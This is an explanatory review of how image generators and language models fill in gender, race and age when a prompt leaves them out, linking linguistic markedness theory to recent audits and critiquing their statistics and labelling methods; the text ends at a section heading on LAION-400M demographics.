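# Unmarked defaults: how generative models fill in the gender, race and other traits a prompt leaves out

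## Marked and unmarked categories, and how an image generator fills in what a prompt leaves out

Text-to-image generators, such as OpenAI's GPT-Image and Google's Imagen, turn a written request (the prompt) into a picture. Users rarely describe a person in full. The prompt "a doctor" gives only an occupation, but the picture must also show a face of some apparent age, skin of some colour, hair, clothes, an expression and a setting, and most viewers will read the figure as a man or a woman. The generator has to choose all these details at once, whereas a novelist or a language model can write "the doctor came in" and leave them open, at least until a pronoun forces a choice of gender.

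Traits like these are called unspecified attributes, because the prompt does not state them but the output must show them. Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, call the result "attribute hallucination". Their examples are a doctor who keeps coming out as a man in a white coat, a wedding cake that is always white and tiered, and a child who smiles outdoors in neat clothes. The paper is a position paper with no measurements, and its formal definition is too broad because it counts any attribute that the prompt does not imply. Every picture of a doctor would qualify, since each one has to show some skin colour. The examples work because they involve repetition, and a hundred male doctors in a row are evidence about the model in a way that a single one is not.

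Auditors therefore study shares over many runs. A model's default distribution is how often it produces each value of an unspecified attribute when someone runs the same prompt many times. It is written P(attribute | prompt), for example the probability of a dark-skinned figure given the prompt "a doctor". Generators start from random numbers, so one prompt yields a different picture each time, and an auditor can estimate the distribution by making n pictures and counting. The estimate of a share p has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). If the true share of women is one half, the standard error is about 11 percentage points with 20 pictures and 2.5 with 400. An auditor who finds no women among 20 doctors still cannot rule out, at the usual 95% level, a true share of almost 14%.

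Who appears when the prompt names no group, P(group | "a doctor"), is a separate question from what else appears when the prompt does name one, for example P(setting, clothing, age | "a Nigerian doctor"). These added traits are the within-group default. A generator could draw women and men equally often for "a doctor" and still put every Nigerian doctor in a village clinic, so doing well on one question does not imply doing well on the other. Naming the group in the prompt can also change the other traits. An auditor could test this by comparing the female-looking figures in the pictures for "a doctor" with the pictures for "a female doctor". Both sets show women, so any difference in setting or dress comes from the added word.

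### Where the terms come from

Nikolai Trubetzkoy and Roman Jakobson, of the Prague School of linguistics, developed a vocabulary for defaults in the 1930s. Trubetzkoy began with pairs of speech sounds in which one member has a feature that the other lacks. The member with the feature is called marked, so d is marked relative to t because the vocal cords vibrate for d and not for t. Trubetzkoy observed that in some positions a language drops the contrast and uses the unmarked member. German speakers, for example, pronounce t but never d at the end of a syllable. Joan Bybee notes in *Markedness* (2010) that Trubetzkoy also expected unmarked sounds to be more frequent in running speech.

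Jakobson carried the idea over from sound to meaning. In *Against markedness (and what to replace it with)*, the linguist Martin Haspelmath (2006) retells Jakobson's example of two Russian words, *osël* (donkey) and *oslíca* (female donkey). *Osël* can refer to a donkey of either sex. But if someone asks "Is that an *oslíca*?" and the answer is "No, an *osël*", the animal is male. The unmarked word, *osël*, has a general reading, which covers the whole category, and a specific one, which covers only the opposite of the marked member. English "poet" and "poetess" work in much the same way. Deborah Tannen describes the unmarked form as "what you think of when you're not thinking anything special". An image generator can use only the specific reading. "Doctor" covers everyone who practises medicine, but the picture shows one kind of doctor.

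From the start, Jakobson thought the distinction reached beyond grammar. In *On Markedness*, Wurzel quotes a 1930 letter in which Jakobson applied it to politics, writing to Trubetzkoy that the Chekists, the early Soviet secret police, assumed everyone belonged to the White Guard, their enemy in the civil war, unless there was proof otherwise in a particular case. Soviet allegiance was therefore the marked element. Half a century later, Linda Waugh argued in *Marked and unmarked* (1982) that students of signs had relied too heavily on the model of speech sounds and would do better with a model drawn from meaning. Waugh applied it to pairs such as male and female, white and black, and sighted and blind. The article's subtitle describes a choice between unequals. A commentary in *Current Approaches to Phonological Theory* makes the same point about oppositions in general, which "set up equivalences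 but they do not create equals". The marked term is narrower and more sharply focused, and the unmarked term covers the rest.

According to the same commentary, markedness depends on context. Voicing, for example, is marked in consonants like d but unmarked in vowels. Similarly, no social group is unmarked in every context. People often take "nurse" to mean a woman, so a man is the marked member and gets the longer name, "male nurse".

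In *Sociology of the unmarked*, the sociologist Wayne Brekhus (1998) applies the distinction between marked and unmarked to social attention. He argues that American sociologists had in practice built a sociology of the marked, giving most of their effort to what was politically salient or out of the ordinary, although unmarked life makes up the vast majority of social life. He keeps the linguists' idea that people leave the ordinary case unnamed and comment on the other one. This idea is worth testing for image generators, because they learn from what people wrote about pictures.

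### Whether English uses "people" like "men"

*Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* (Bailey, Williams and Cimpian, 2022) is the largest direct test of an unmarked social category in text. Earlier psychologists had found that volunteers asked to think of an example of a person describe a man more often than a woman, but their samples rarely exceeded a few hundred people. Bailey and colleagues tested whether written English on the web shows the same bias.

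The researchers used word embeddings from the May 2017 edition of Common Crawl, a collection of nearly three billion web pages with over 630 billion words. An embedding is a list of numbers, 300 in this case, that an algorithm assigns to a word based on the words that appear around it. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. Similarity is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is close to 1 for words that people use interchangeably. In these embeddings, "scientist" scores 0.767 with "researcher", 0.204 with "smart" and 0.036 with "instead". The researchers chose 30 words for people ("someone", "humanity"), 38 for women and 36 for men, and compared the similarities.

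Words for people were closer to words for men than to words for women. The average difference in cosine was only 0.017, but cosines varied little, so the standardised effect was 0.465, which is conventionally medium-sized. For comparison, the familiar link of science with men and arts with women has an effect of 1.24 in similar data. Words that describe people were also closer to words for men, with effects of 0.286 for a list of 538 character traits, 0.194 for another list of 178 traits, and 0.264 for 252 verbs for things people do or undergo.

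A further result bears on how a model might portray a named group. If "people" overlaps with "men", Bailey and colleagues reasoned, then words for men should sit near all kinds of human traits, while words for women should sit near the traits that stereotype assigns to women. Older studies could not have seen this, because they used a double difference. Write s(M, m) for the similarity of words for men to masculine traits, s(M, f) for their similarity to feminine traits, and likewise with W for words for women. The older score is

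[s(M, m) − s(W, m)] − [s(M, f) − s(W, f)]

and the same four terms can be rearranged as

[s(M, m) − s(M, f)] + [s(W, f) − s(W, m)].

The left bracket is now the tilt of the words for men and the right bracket the tilt of the words for women. A large sum could come from either, so Bailey and colleagues measured them separately. On the 145 traits from the longer list that all three raters judged stereotypical of one sex, words for women tilted towards feminine traits by 0.016, while words for men tilted towards masculine ones by 0.003, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. On the second trait list, the tilts were 0.014 for women and 0.002 for men. With verbs, the tilt for women was 0.022, and words for men tilted very slightly towards the feminine verbs.

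The main result held in preregistered replications with a different embedding method, in a corpus of biomedical research and clinical notes, and after the researchers removed words such as "he" and "man" that writers sometimes use for anyone. The asymmetry in the traits is less certain. Its p-values for words for women were 0.039 and 0.049 on the two trait lists, and only the verbs gave a decisive figure. The test also compares averages, so it shows that words for women lean one way, which doesn't quite mean that their range is narrow. The study did not cover race, nonbinary people or languages other than English. It analyzed only text, so it makes a male default in pictures of "a person" plausible but did not measure one.

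### Haspelmath's objection

Haspelmath reviewed the history of the term "markedness" to argue that linguists should stop using it. He counts twelve senses of the word, which fall into four groups. "Marked" can mean more complex, in the way that "bitch" is more specific than "dog"; harder to say or process; or abnormal, in the sense of rare in texts, in the world or across languages. It can also refer to the tendency of several of these properties to occur together. Linguists switch between the senses without noticing, and Haspelmath argues that a plainer word is available for each.

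In vocabulary and grammar, "frequent" is usually a plainer word for "unmarked". Speakers save effort by using shorter forms for what they say often and longer forms for what they say rarely. That is enough to explain "priest" and "priestess" in a profession of men and "nurse" and "male nurse" in a profession of women. The words change when the frequencies change. After Europeans brought sheep to Chiapas in Mexico, speakers of the Mayan language Tzeltal called them "cotton deer". Sheep then became the more important animal, and in one variety of Tzeltal the old word for deer now means sheep, so speakers who mean a deer have to add "wild". *Explaining grammatical coding asymmetries* restates the argument with predictability in place of frequency. If nine in ten nurses are women, learning that a nurse is a woman gives 0.15 bits of information and learning that a nurse is a man gives 3.3 bits,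 so a speaker who saves effort will mention gender only when the nurse is a man.

Haspelmath considers whether unmarked words might be frequent because they fit more contexts, rather than unmarked because they are frequent. For example, people ask "how deep is it?" even about shallow water. But "deep" occurs 97 times per million words of English and "shallow" 15 times, and such questions are too rare to explain the gap. He also distinguishes frequency in text from frequency in the world, since beetles far outnumber dogs but people write more about dogs.

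One of his examples closely resembles the problem of the unspecified person. In the Maidu language *majdy* means "human being", but listeners take it to mean a Maidu person unless the speaker adds a qualifier, as in *wolem majdy*, a white person. Some linguists gave the word two meanings. Haspelmath thinks it means only "human being", and listeners infer that the person is Maidu because a speaker who meant an outsider would have said so. On this account the default comes from what listeners have learned to expect from people who use the word.

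This is a convincing case against markedness as an explanation. Calling men the unmarked category renames the fact that a generator draws a man for "a doctor" without explaining it. Markedness holds up better as a description. Bybee agrees that the term has lost its value where it means little more than "unusual", but still maintains that the asymmetries are "real and deserve an explanation", probably several. One of these asymmetries is unequal naming. It can be measured by comparing how often captions mention the sex in pictures of female doctors and in pictures of male doctors, without knowing whether the cause is frequency, habit or prejudice.

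Researchers who study image generators already use the idea in this descriptive way. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) compares the text a commercial system writes when it expands a prompt such as "a living room" with the text it writes when the same prompt names a country. The markedness score is one minus the cosine similarity of the two texts. The researchers point out that a high score is not a fault in itself, because a living room in Italy may well look different. The low scores are more interesting because they show which countries are closest to the system's default.

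The web study is also some evidence against the simplest frequency account. Words for men were not significantly more common than words for women in that corpus, yet "people" still leaned towards men. Haspelmath could reply that the relevant frequency may be how often writers use "person" or "someone" to refer to a man, which the study did not measure.

### Three predictions

Applied to image generators, markedness makes three predictions that data could refute.

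When a prompt leaves out a trait such as gender or race, an image generator should fill it in with the unmarked group. Pictures of "a doctor" should then show one group more often than it occurs in some reference population, and for "a nurse" it may be a different group. The measured skew depends on which reference is used. A generator that draws 65% of doctors as men could match its training images exactly and still overstate the share of men among working doctors. If the outputs are more skewed than the training data, this is called bias amplification, and frequency in the data cannot fully explain it.

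If markedness shapes how people write captions, then among pictures that show a given group, the share of captions that mention the group should be higher for marked groups than for unmarked ones. This difference should be larger where the marked group is unexpected. Haspelmath's economy principle predicts the same pattern, so finding it would not show which account is right. The finding would still matter for image generators, because they learn from the captions regardless of why people wrote them that way.

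When a prompt names a group, an image generator should portray it with less variety if the group is marked. An auditor can measure that variety by its entropy. If pictures of "a man" spread evenly over eight kinds of setting, their entropy is 3 bits. If half the pictures of "a woman" show a home and the rest divide evenly between a garden and a shop, their entropy is 1.5 bits. The tilt that Bailey and colleagues found in words for women supports the prediction that marked groups are portrayed more narrowly, but doesn't establish it. A narrower portrayal could also arise because the training data contains fewer pictures of a group, and so less variety. To rule this out, a study would have to compare groups with similar numbers of training pictures.

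### From training data to finished picture

A default can arise at several points when a model generates an image, and a short outline of the process helps distinguish them.

Developers train image generators on very large collections of images and captions, much of it from the web. Who appears in the images and what the captions mention can both shape a model's defaults. A model trained on thousands of pictures captioned "doctor" learns what those doctors look like, including whatever the captions leave out.

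The text encoder turns a prompt into numbers that guide the image generation. Many generators have used CLIP for this, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Researchers have tested CLIP directly for markedness. Because the encoder learned from human writing, its numbers for "doctor" can already be closer to those for "man" than to those for "woman" before image generation begins.

The image model then makes the picture in one of two main ways. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little at each step, using the encoded prompt, until a picture remains. A token-by-token model treats the picture as a sequence of small coded pieces and predicts them one after another, much as a language model predicts words. Both involve chance, so the same prompt can produce different pictures. Both also have settings that reduce variety to fit the prompt more closely, the main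 one in diffusion models being guidance. If a model has learned to associate "doctor" mostly with men, a setting that favours the most doctor-like picture can increase the share of men further.

After the main training, developers usually add preference tuning, which teaches the model to favour outputs that human raters like, or that another model predicts they will like. The raters may care only about beauty or sharpness, but if the pictures they prefer also tend to show young, light-skinned people, the tuning will favour those traits too.

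Prompt revision is the last part to join the system and the first to act on a request. Urman and colleagues describe how commercial systems pass the user's words to a language model, which expands, translates or otherwise rewrites them before the image model receives anything. They studied DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. Users typically cannot switch the revision off, and while developers can read the revised prompt through the programming interface, visitors to the website do not see it. For the default distribution this means an extra sum. If r stands for a possible revised prompt, then

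P(attribute | user's prompt) = Σ P(r | user's prompt) × P(attribute | r),

with the sum running over all the revisions the language model might write. Suppose it turns "a doctor" into "a female doctor" half the time and "a male doctor" the other half. The pictures will then come out close to even, however lopsided the image model would have been on its own. The reverse can happen too, with a fairly balanced image model behind a language model that always writes "he". Someone who sees only the finished pictures cannot tell these cases apart. That is the complaint Urman and colleagues make about earlier audits of cultural bias, which treated the whole system as one piece.

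### Labels for people who do not exist

For all these measurements, auditors label the pictures using human raters, a classifier that sorts faces into categories, or a model that can answer questions about images. Urman and colleagues had a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, describe each picture in detail and then analysed the wording of the descriptions. All of these methods measure perceived gender or perceived race, which is the label an observer gives to a depicted figure.

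A gender or race label on a generated image describes only how observers read the picture, because the figure has no identity for the label to match. A label on a photograph can be wrong about a real person, who could correct it. "70% of the doctors were men" therefore means that observers read 70% of the generated doctors as men. Observers rely on cues such as hair length, clothing and make-up, which are matters of convention, so a generator that draws women with short hair may appear to produce more men in an audit than one that gives every woman long hair. An audit with only two gender labels cannot count nonbinary figures, and it is unclear what a picture of one would have to look like. Race is even harder to label, because skin tone changes with the lighting, the same tone occurs in groups with different names, and raters in Brazil and the United States divide the groups differently.

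Classifiers add errors of their own, which distort the results most when the outputs are most skewed. Suppose human raters would see women in 5% of a set of pictures. A classifier that misses one woman in ten and labels 4% of the men as women will give a figure of 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.04, or 8.3%, which is two thirds too high. An auditor can correct this error only after checking the classifier against human raters. Subtracting 4% from the 8.3% and dividing by 0.86, which is the sum of the two rates of correct labels (0.90 and 0.96) minus one, gives the original 5%.

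Urman and colleagues acknowledge that vision-language models have biases, but argue that comparing contexts reduces the problem because the same model describes all the pictures. This holds when errors are equal across the groups, but not when a classifier does worse on darker skin or unfamiliar dress, because the error then differs between the groups being compared. Comparing the labels with census or employment figures raises a related problem. Those figures usually record what people report about themselves, while the audit records how a stranger would read a face, and the two can disagree even for real people.

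## What current models produce when no group is named

The simplest test of the first prediction is to ask a generator for a person, without describing them, and count who appears. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, ran this test on two commercial systems, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (nicknamed Nano Banana) and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, in the versions available on 28 January 2026. The four prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Each system ran each prompt 400 times, producing 3,200 pictures in total. Balestri used DeepFace, an open-source face-analysis program, to classify every figure by gender, race and age, and measured skin colour separately, from the pixels.

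### Two systems with opposite genders

DeepFace classified 96.4% of all the faces as white (95.9% for Gemini and 96.9% for GPT Image 1.5). It labelled no faces as Black or Asian in Gemini's 1,600 pictures. If the labels are right, the true share of Black faces in Gemini's output is very probably below 0.2%. In GPT Image 1.5's pictures, DeepFace labelled 38 faces as Black and six as Asian. Most of the people pictured were young adults, with a mean estimated age of 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT Image 1.5.

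The two systems skewed in opposite directions on gender. Women made up 93.7% of Gemini's figures, while men made up 70.6% of GPT Image 1.5's. Pooling the two gives 61.5% women, a milder imbalance than either system produced.

| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini | Mean age, GPT Image 1.5 | Mean age, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% | 33.7 | 24.1 |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% | 32.9 | 25.3 |
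| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% | 31.2 | 28.1 |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% | 29.0 | 28.5 |

Balestri's 70.6% is an average across four wordings with very different results. Without "someone", the average would be 85%. GPT Image 1.5's gender default for an unspecified person therefore depends on the wording. The results range from 27.5% to 99.2%, and with 400 pictures for each wording, that range is far too wide to be chance.

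The effect of wording in Gemini is small in percentage points, and Balestri calls it negligible, but the odds of getting a man are about thirty times higher with "a human being" than with "someone". The four wordings fall in the same order in both systems, from most men to fewest. This would happen by chance only one time in 24, so the words may well carry similar associations in both systems, even though the overall share of men is very different.

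These results support the first prediction for race but only partly for gender. The web study by Bailey and colleagues would suggest a male default for "a person", and in 2023 Ghosh and Caliskan found that Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a person" most resembled light-skinned Western men. Gemini's default is female instead. GPT Image 1.5 also contradicts the prediction when the prompt says "someone", the only wording for which it draws mostly women. "Someone" was among the words for people that leaned towards men on average in the web study. Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected an older male bias, but an outside audit cannot show this.

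### How far the design supports the figures

All the race and gender labels come from one classifier, DeepFace, and Balestri reports no check of them against human raters. This is a minor problem for the gender difference between the two systems. If DeepFace misses a fraction *a* of the women and labels a fraction *b* of the men as women, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (1 − *a* − *b*). Such errors shrink the difference, and they could create a false one only if the error rates differed between the systems.

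The race results are harder to trust, because they were nearly the same for both systems, and a classifier that labels almost everyone white would also have produced them. Balestri's skin measurements give some reason for doubt. They sort faces by Fitzpatrick type, a dermatology scale that runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest). Converting the percentages back into counts gives 245 Gemini faces in Type IV or darker, which is medium to dark skin. DeepFace labelled only 65 Gemini faces as something other than white, so it must have labelled at least 180 of those 245 white. GPT Image 1.5 has the opposite mismatch. DeepFace labelled 38 of its faces Black, but only four of all its faces were Type IV or darker, so at least 34 of the faces labelled Black had skin that the other method measured as fairly light.

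Either method could be wrong. Balestri notes that the systems often gave women blush and warm make-up, which registers as darker skin, and the correction for lighting may also have shifted colours. Race labels also depend on more than skin colour. It is safest to conclude that both systems rarely drew anyone DeepFace would label Black or Asian, and to give little weight to the exact figure of 96%. The systems also differed in skin tone despite the shared label. For "a person", 71% of Gemini's faces were Type III or darker, compared with 6% of GPT Image 1.5's.

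Balestri included the word "photorealistic" in every prompt to get realistic faces instead of cartoons, and it worked, since the software found a face in every picture. But people seldom call a photograph photorealistic. They use the word for paintings and computer graphics that look like photographs, and those pictures may have typical subjects of their own. Without a set of pictures made from "a person" alone, we can't tell how much the word contributed to the young, light-skinned default. The comparisons between the four wordings are more reliable because all four included the word, although it could still interact differently with "someone" than with "a human being".

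Balestri also does not discuss prompt revision, in which a language model rewrites each prompt before the image model receives it. Urman and colleagues used a setup with this step when they audited GPT Image 1.5 in April 2026. Balestri's prompts went through a different route, Microsoft's Azure service, and may have reached the image model unchanged. If they were rewritten, the rewriting could have caused the jump between "a human being" and "someone". The percentages would still describe what a customer receives, but they would be much weaker evidence of what the image model learned.

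### Prompts that give a job, a surname or a scene

Few users ask for "a human being", and the prompts in many early audits named an occupation instead. In *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni and colleagues compared DALL-E 2 with two early versions of Stable Diffusion and found that all three showed white people and men too often. To avoid labelling individual faces, they grouped pictures by visual similarity and compared the groups. In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023), Naik and Nushi tested DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion and found that one gender or race was nearly absent from the images of some occupations. Both studies tested models that have since been replaced several times.

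Newer audits mostly found similar results for race, though with less extreme figures than Balestri's. *BAFIS* (2026), which tested occupation prompts in English and German, found a significant preference for white faces in every model and both languages. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) found a white share of 59.1% across 8,000 occupation pictures, rising from 56.7% in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 62.0% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Those models date from 2022 to 2024, and the prompts name jobs, so the gap between 59% and 96% could come from the models, the prompts or the way the researchers labelled faces.

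*BAFIS* is less alarming on gender than the 2023 audits. The models it tested were no more skewed than German employment statistics, and in technical and engineering jobs all but one drew a smaller share of men than those statistics show. The models could still be amplifying bias, because amplification is measured against the training data.

*Newer Is Not Fairer* also tested wording by comparing the share of men across five phrasings for each occupation. The standard deviation across phrasings averaged 9.6 percentage points in the oldest model and 13.3 in the newest, and the researchers concluded that the newest model is less biased but more sensitive to phrasing. However, each phrasing had only 20 pictures, so chance alone produces a standard deviation of 11 points if half the figures are men and 6.7 points if nine in ten are. A model that moves closer to an even split will therefore look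 more sensitive even if phrasing has no effect. Balestri's result is much better evidence that wording matters, because it is based on 400 pictures for each wording.

A prompt can also hint at a group without naming it. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) used prompts that mention a surname, job or place, such as "person with the last name Chen", and compared the racial mix of the pictures with the matching US census figures. It measured the gap as total variation distance, which is the share of pictures that would have to show someone of another race to match the census. The average was 0.310 for Flux Schnell, a 2024 model, and 0.312 for Google's Imagen-4 Fast, or nearly a third of the pictures. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, also from 2024, did worse.

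The errors varied widely by surname and place. For the surnames Schmidt, Chen and Kim, every model came within 0.1 of the census, so a surname can evidently change the default a great deal. The largest gaps were for surnames and places where more than 40% of people are Black, and Imagen-4 Fast fell short of the census share of Black people for every prompt where that share was above 5%.

In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned sentences that other researchers had collected to record stereotypes into 4,705 short descriptions of whole scenes. The descriptions leave the stereotyped trait open, as in "A person sprinting on a track field". Alibaba's Qwen-Image generated three pictures for each, and the researchers kept the 1,831 scenes in which its pictures leaned towards the stereotype. For those scenes, a vision-language model classified 52.5% of the pictures as showing the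 stereotyped trait and 5.4% as showing the opposite one. A second judge gave 37.0% and 3.5%.

Those percentages are high because the researchers picked the scenes for their stereotyped results. Before the selection, only about a third of the scenes leaned that way. The study does show that different models share many of the same defaults. Stable Diffusion 3 was not used in the selection, yet its average score on a stereotyping scale from 0 to 5 was 1.86 for all the scenes and 3.15 for the selected ones. On the selected scenes, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 scored 3.49 and Google's Nano Banana 2 scored 3.16. Nano Banana 2's score covers only the pictures it produced, as it returned nothing for 21.2% of the requests, mostly those about race, religion and professions. All four models drew a white couple when asked for a woman in a wedding dress beside a groom at an outdoor ceremony.

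GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, both from 2026, are the newest generators in these audits. Defaults can change with each release, so the figures may not hold for systems released later that year. Models also have defaults for traits that audits don't usually count, such as attractiveness. Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, tested 27 systems with prompts that never mentioned looks. In all 23 systems with enough rated pictures, human raters found the generated faces more attractive than photographs of real people.

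### Objects without people

A picture of a car has no gender or race to count, so Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, looked for a default indirectly by checking which group's car the ordinary car resembles. The neutral prompt was "car, one product only, no people", and nine other prompts added a group, as in "car for women" or "car for elderly". The revised version, from 2026, covers eight kinds of object and five models: GPT Image-1, Imagen 4, FLUX.2 Pro, Qwen-Image and the older Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), from 2023. Each model made 20 pictures per prompt, for a total of 8,000.

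The language model GPT-4o described each picture by eight attributes, such as colour, body type and background. A human annotator, one of the researchers, agreed with 92.3% of a sample of these labels. For each attribute, Choi and colleagues then compared the neutral pictures with a group's pictures using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the shares of each value in the two sets, and M is their average, it is

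JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M).

The divergence is 0 when the two sets have the same shares and 1 when they have no value in common. If all the neutral cars are silver and half the cars for some group are silver and half pink, the divergence for colour is 0.31. A group's score is the average over the attributes. As in the markedness score that Urman and colleagues computed for countries, the group whose name changes the output least is closest to the default.

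Averaged over all models and objects, the neutral version was closest to the version for middle-aged people (0.222), followed by white people (0.234) and men (0.266). It was furthest from the versions for elderly people (0.302), women (0.295) and Latinx people (0.291). GPT Image-1, for example, drew a sedan in all 20 neutral pictures and all 20 for middle-aged people, but a hatchback in all 20 for young adults and an SUV in 19 of the 20 for Black people.

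Choi and colleagues conclude that neutral objects most resemble those for middle-aged people, white people and men. The age finding is the most consistent, because middle-aged people were among the two closest groups in all five models. The race and gender findings depend on the model. FLUX.2 Pro's neutral objects were closer to those for women (a distance of 0.286) than to those for men (0.317), and Qwen-Image's were marginally closer to those for Asian people than to those for white people. The order of the groups also varied between kinds of object. The average correlation was a modest 0.37, though the researchers call the order robust.

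Two sets of 20 pictures will differ somewhat by chance, which pushes every score above zero. In a test that shuffled the labels, 269 of the 360 combinations of model, object and group differed from the neutral version by more than chance would explain, at the 1% level. Only 18 of SDXL's 72 combinations did, and none of those involved men or middle-aged people, so its ranking means little.

Some models treated "for White people" as a request for a white product. Qwen-Image made all 20 of those cars white, although its neutral car was usually silver, and it produced black backpacks when the prompt said "for Black people." Making the cars white increases the distance between the neutral car and the one for white people, so the score may understate their resemblance.

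A low score for middle-aged people could mean that the model's ordinary car is already styled for middle-aged buyers. It could equally mean that the model has learned no particular style for them, so adding the words changes nothing. The scores cannot distinguish between these readings, but in either case the group is "unmarked" in the descriptive sense, because it gets no special version.

### Characters in stories

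Researchers long focused mainly on cases where a language model gives a character a gender, though a model can also leave gender out. In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) asked five models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, for stories about people whose gender and race the prompt left open, and inferred both from pronouns and names. Minority groups were often missing. When a story had a stronger and a weaker role, characters from some of these groups were hundreds or even thousands of times more likely to get the weaker one, a disparity that counting who appears would have missed.

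Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, tested models with stories about talking animals, which English allows a writer to call "he", "she", "it" or simply "the bear". The models were given a line to complete in which an animal says, for example, "I must go to the river" and arrives there. The researchers varied the animal (seven kinds), the place (four) and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the text is, and ran each combination 50 times. Six models, released in 2024 and 2025, wrote 23,800 stories. A program then identified the pronouns that referred to the animal.

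Across all the stories, 57.2% of the animals were neutral or had no pronoun, 40.6% were male and 2.2% were female. The models differed widely, and so did the people who had completed almost the same line for an earlier survey. The last column below gives the share of animals that were female, excluding the neutral stories.

| Writer | Neutral or no pronoun | Male | Female | Female share of gendered characters |
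|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People (survey) | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

Finkley and colleagues report that the models were six times less likely than people to write a female character. But people were surveyed only on river stories, where the models wrote more female characters than they did elsewhere. On river stories alone, the figures are 2.8% for the models and 13.4% for people, a factor of just under five. The 1,327 respondents were readers of *The Pudding*, an online magazine, and may not write like the general public.

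The river stories show how neutral wording can remove one group almost entirely. The models left 65.6% of the animals without a gender and made only 2.8% female, compared with 13.4% in the survey. If they had divided the gendered animals the way people did, with one female in four, 8.7% of all the animals would have been female. The fall therefore comes partly from the larger neutral share and partly from a steeper male skew among the animals that still got a gender. Compared with the survey, male characters fell by about a fifth and female characters by about four fifths.

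The models used neutral wording more for some animals than for others. In effect, "it" replaced "she" in many of the cases where "she" was most likely, while "he" stayed where it was already common. People made cats female more often than any other animal, but in the river stories the models left 88.6% of cats without a gender, compared with 52.7% in the survey. The models left 35.9% of dogs neutral, a smaller share than people did, and only 19 of the 3,400 dogs in the full set were female.

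Melanie Walsh, the senior researcher, told UW News in *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) that AI companies may be using neutrality to avoid gender bias in ambiguous cases. Her explanation is a hypothesis, since the team could only test the models from outside. It fits the large difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, which come from the same company, although their training data may also differ.

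The paper's stronger claim is that relying on neutrality can make gender bias worse, but the comparison between models suggests the opposite. GPT-5.1 wrote far fewer neutral characters than GPT-4o, yet its share of male characters was higher (65.2% versus 40.2%) and its share of female characters was lower (1.8% versus 2.8%). OLMo3 wrote the highest share of neutral characters, and among the characters it did gender, it came closest to the human ratio. Less neutral wording would probably not bring back female characters unless the male default also changed. Counting neutral characters alongside male ones can make that default look weaker than it is.

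Neutral wording in these stories was almost always "it" or the animal's name repeated. Only two stories used "they" for a single animal. Because writers don't normally call a person "it", the same models may well behave differently with human characters. Finkley and colleagues did not test this.

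## Who appears in the training images

An image generator's defaults might simply copy the people in its training data. Nobody outside the companies can check this for the newest systems. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have become cautious about disclosing what they train on. Stability AI trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on the open LAION collections, but in 2024 it described the data behind Stable Diffusion 3.5 only as "a wide variety of data", some of it synthetic.

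Researchers therefore study the open collections. One of the largest studies covers LAION-400M, which the non-profit LAION published in 2021. The dataset contains about 400 million web images, each captioned with its alt text, the short description that a page's author attaches for screen readers and search engines.

### Labelling 200 million people

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the people in the 375.7 million image-caption pairs that were still downloadable in September 2022. An object detector drew a box around each person. The researchers discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels were unreliable below that size. This left 199.9 million people in 107.5 million images.

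For gender, three vision-language models labelled a sample of three million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The researchers then trained a smaller classifier on 100,000 boxes, almost all of which the three models had labelled the same way, and used it to label the whole collection.

Labeling race took an extra step. The researchers searched the captions for words tied to each of seven groups, such as "Filipino" or "Persian", and had the three models label a million images per group. They kept a person only if all three labels matched the group that the caption word suggested. The labels matched for 33.5% of the images retrieved for the Black category but only 2.7% of those retrieved for the Latino category.

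Two people then labelled 648 of the images by hand. To compare labels, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On race, the classifier's agreement with the humans averaged 0.638, almost as high as the humans' agreement with each other, which was 0.654. The humans often disagreed, especially over who looked white, Latino or Middle Eastern. On gender, the classifier never confused men with women, though it sometimes guessed a gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden.

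The caption search may also have biased the classifier, which learned each group from people whose captions named a group or country. If caption writers name these more often when someone wears traditional dress, the classifier may have learned the dress along with the face, and may miss members of the same group who wear suits. The human check does little to prevent this, because the annotators saw the same clothes.

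### A slight male majority and a large white one

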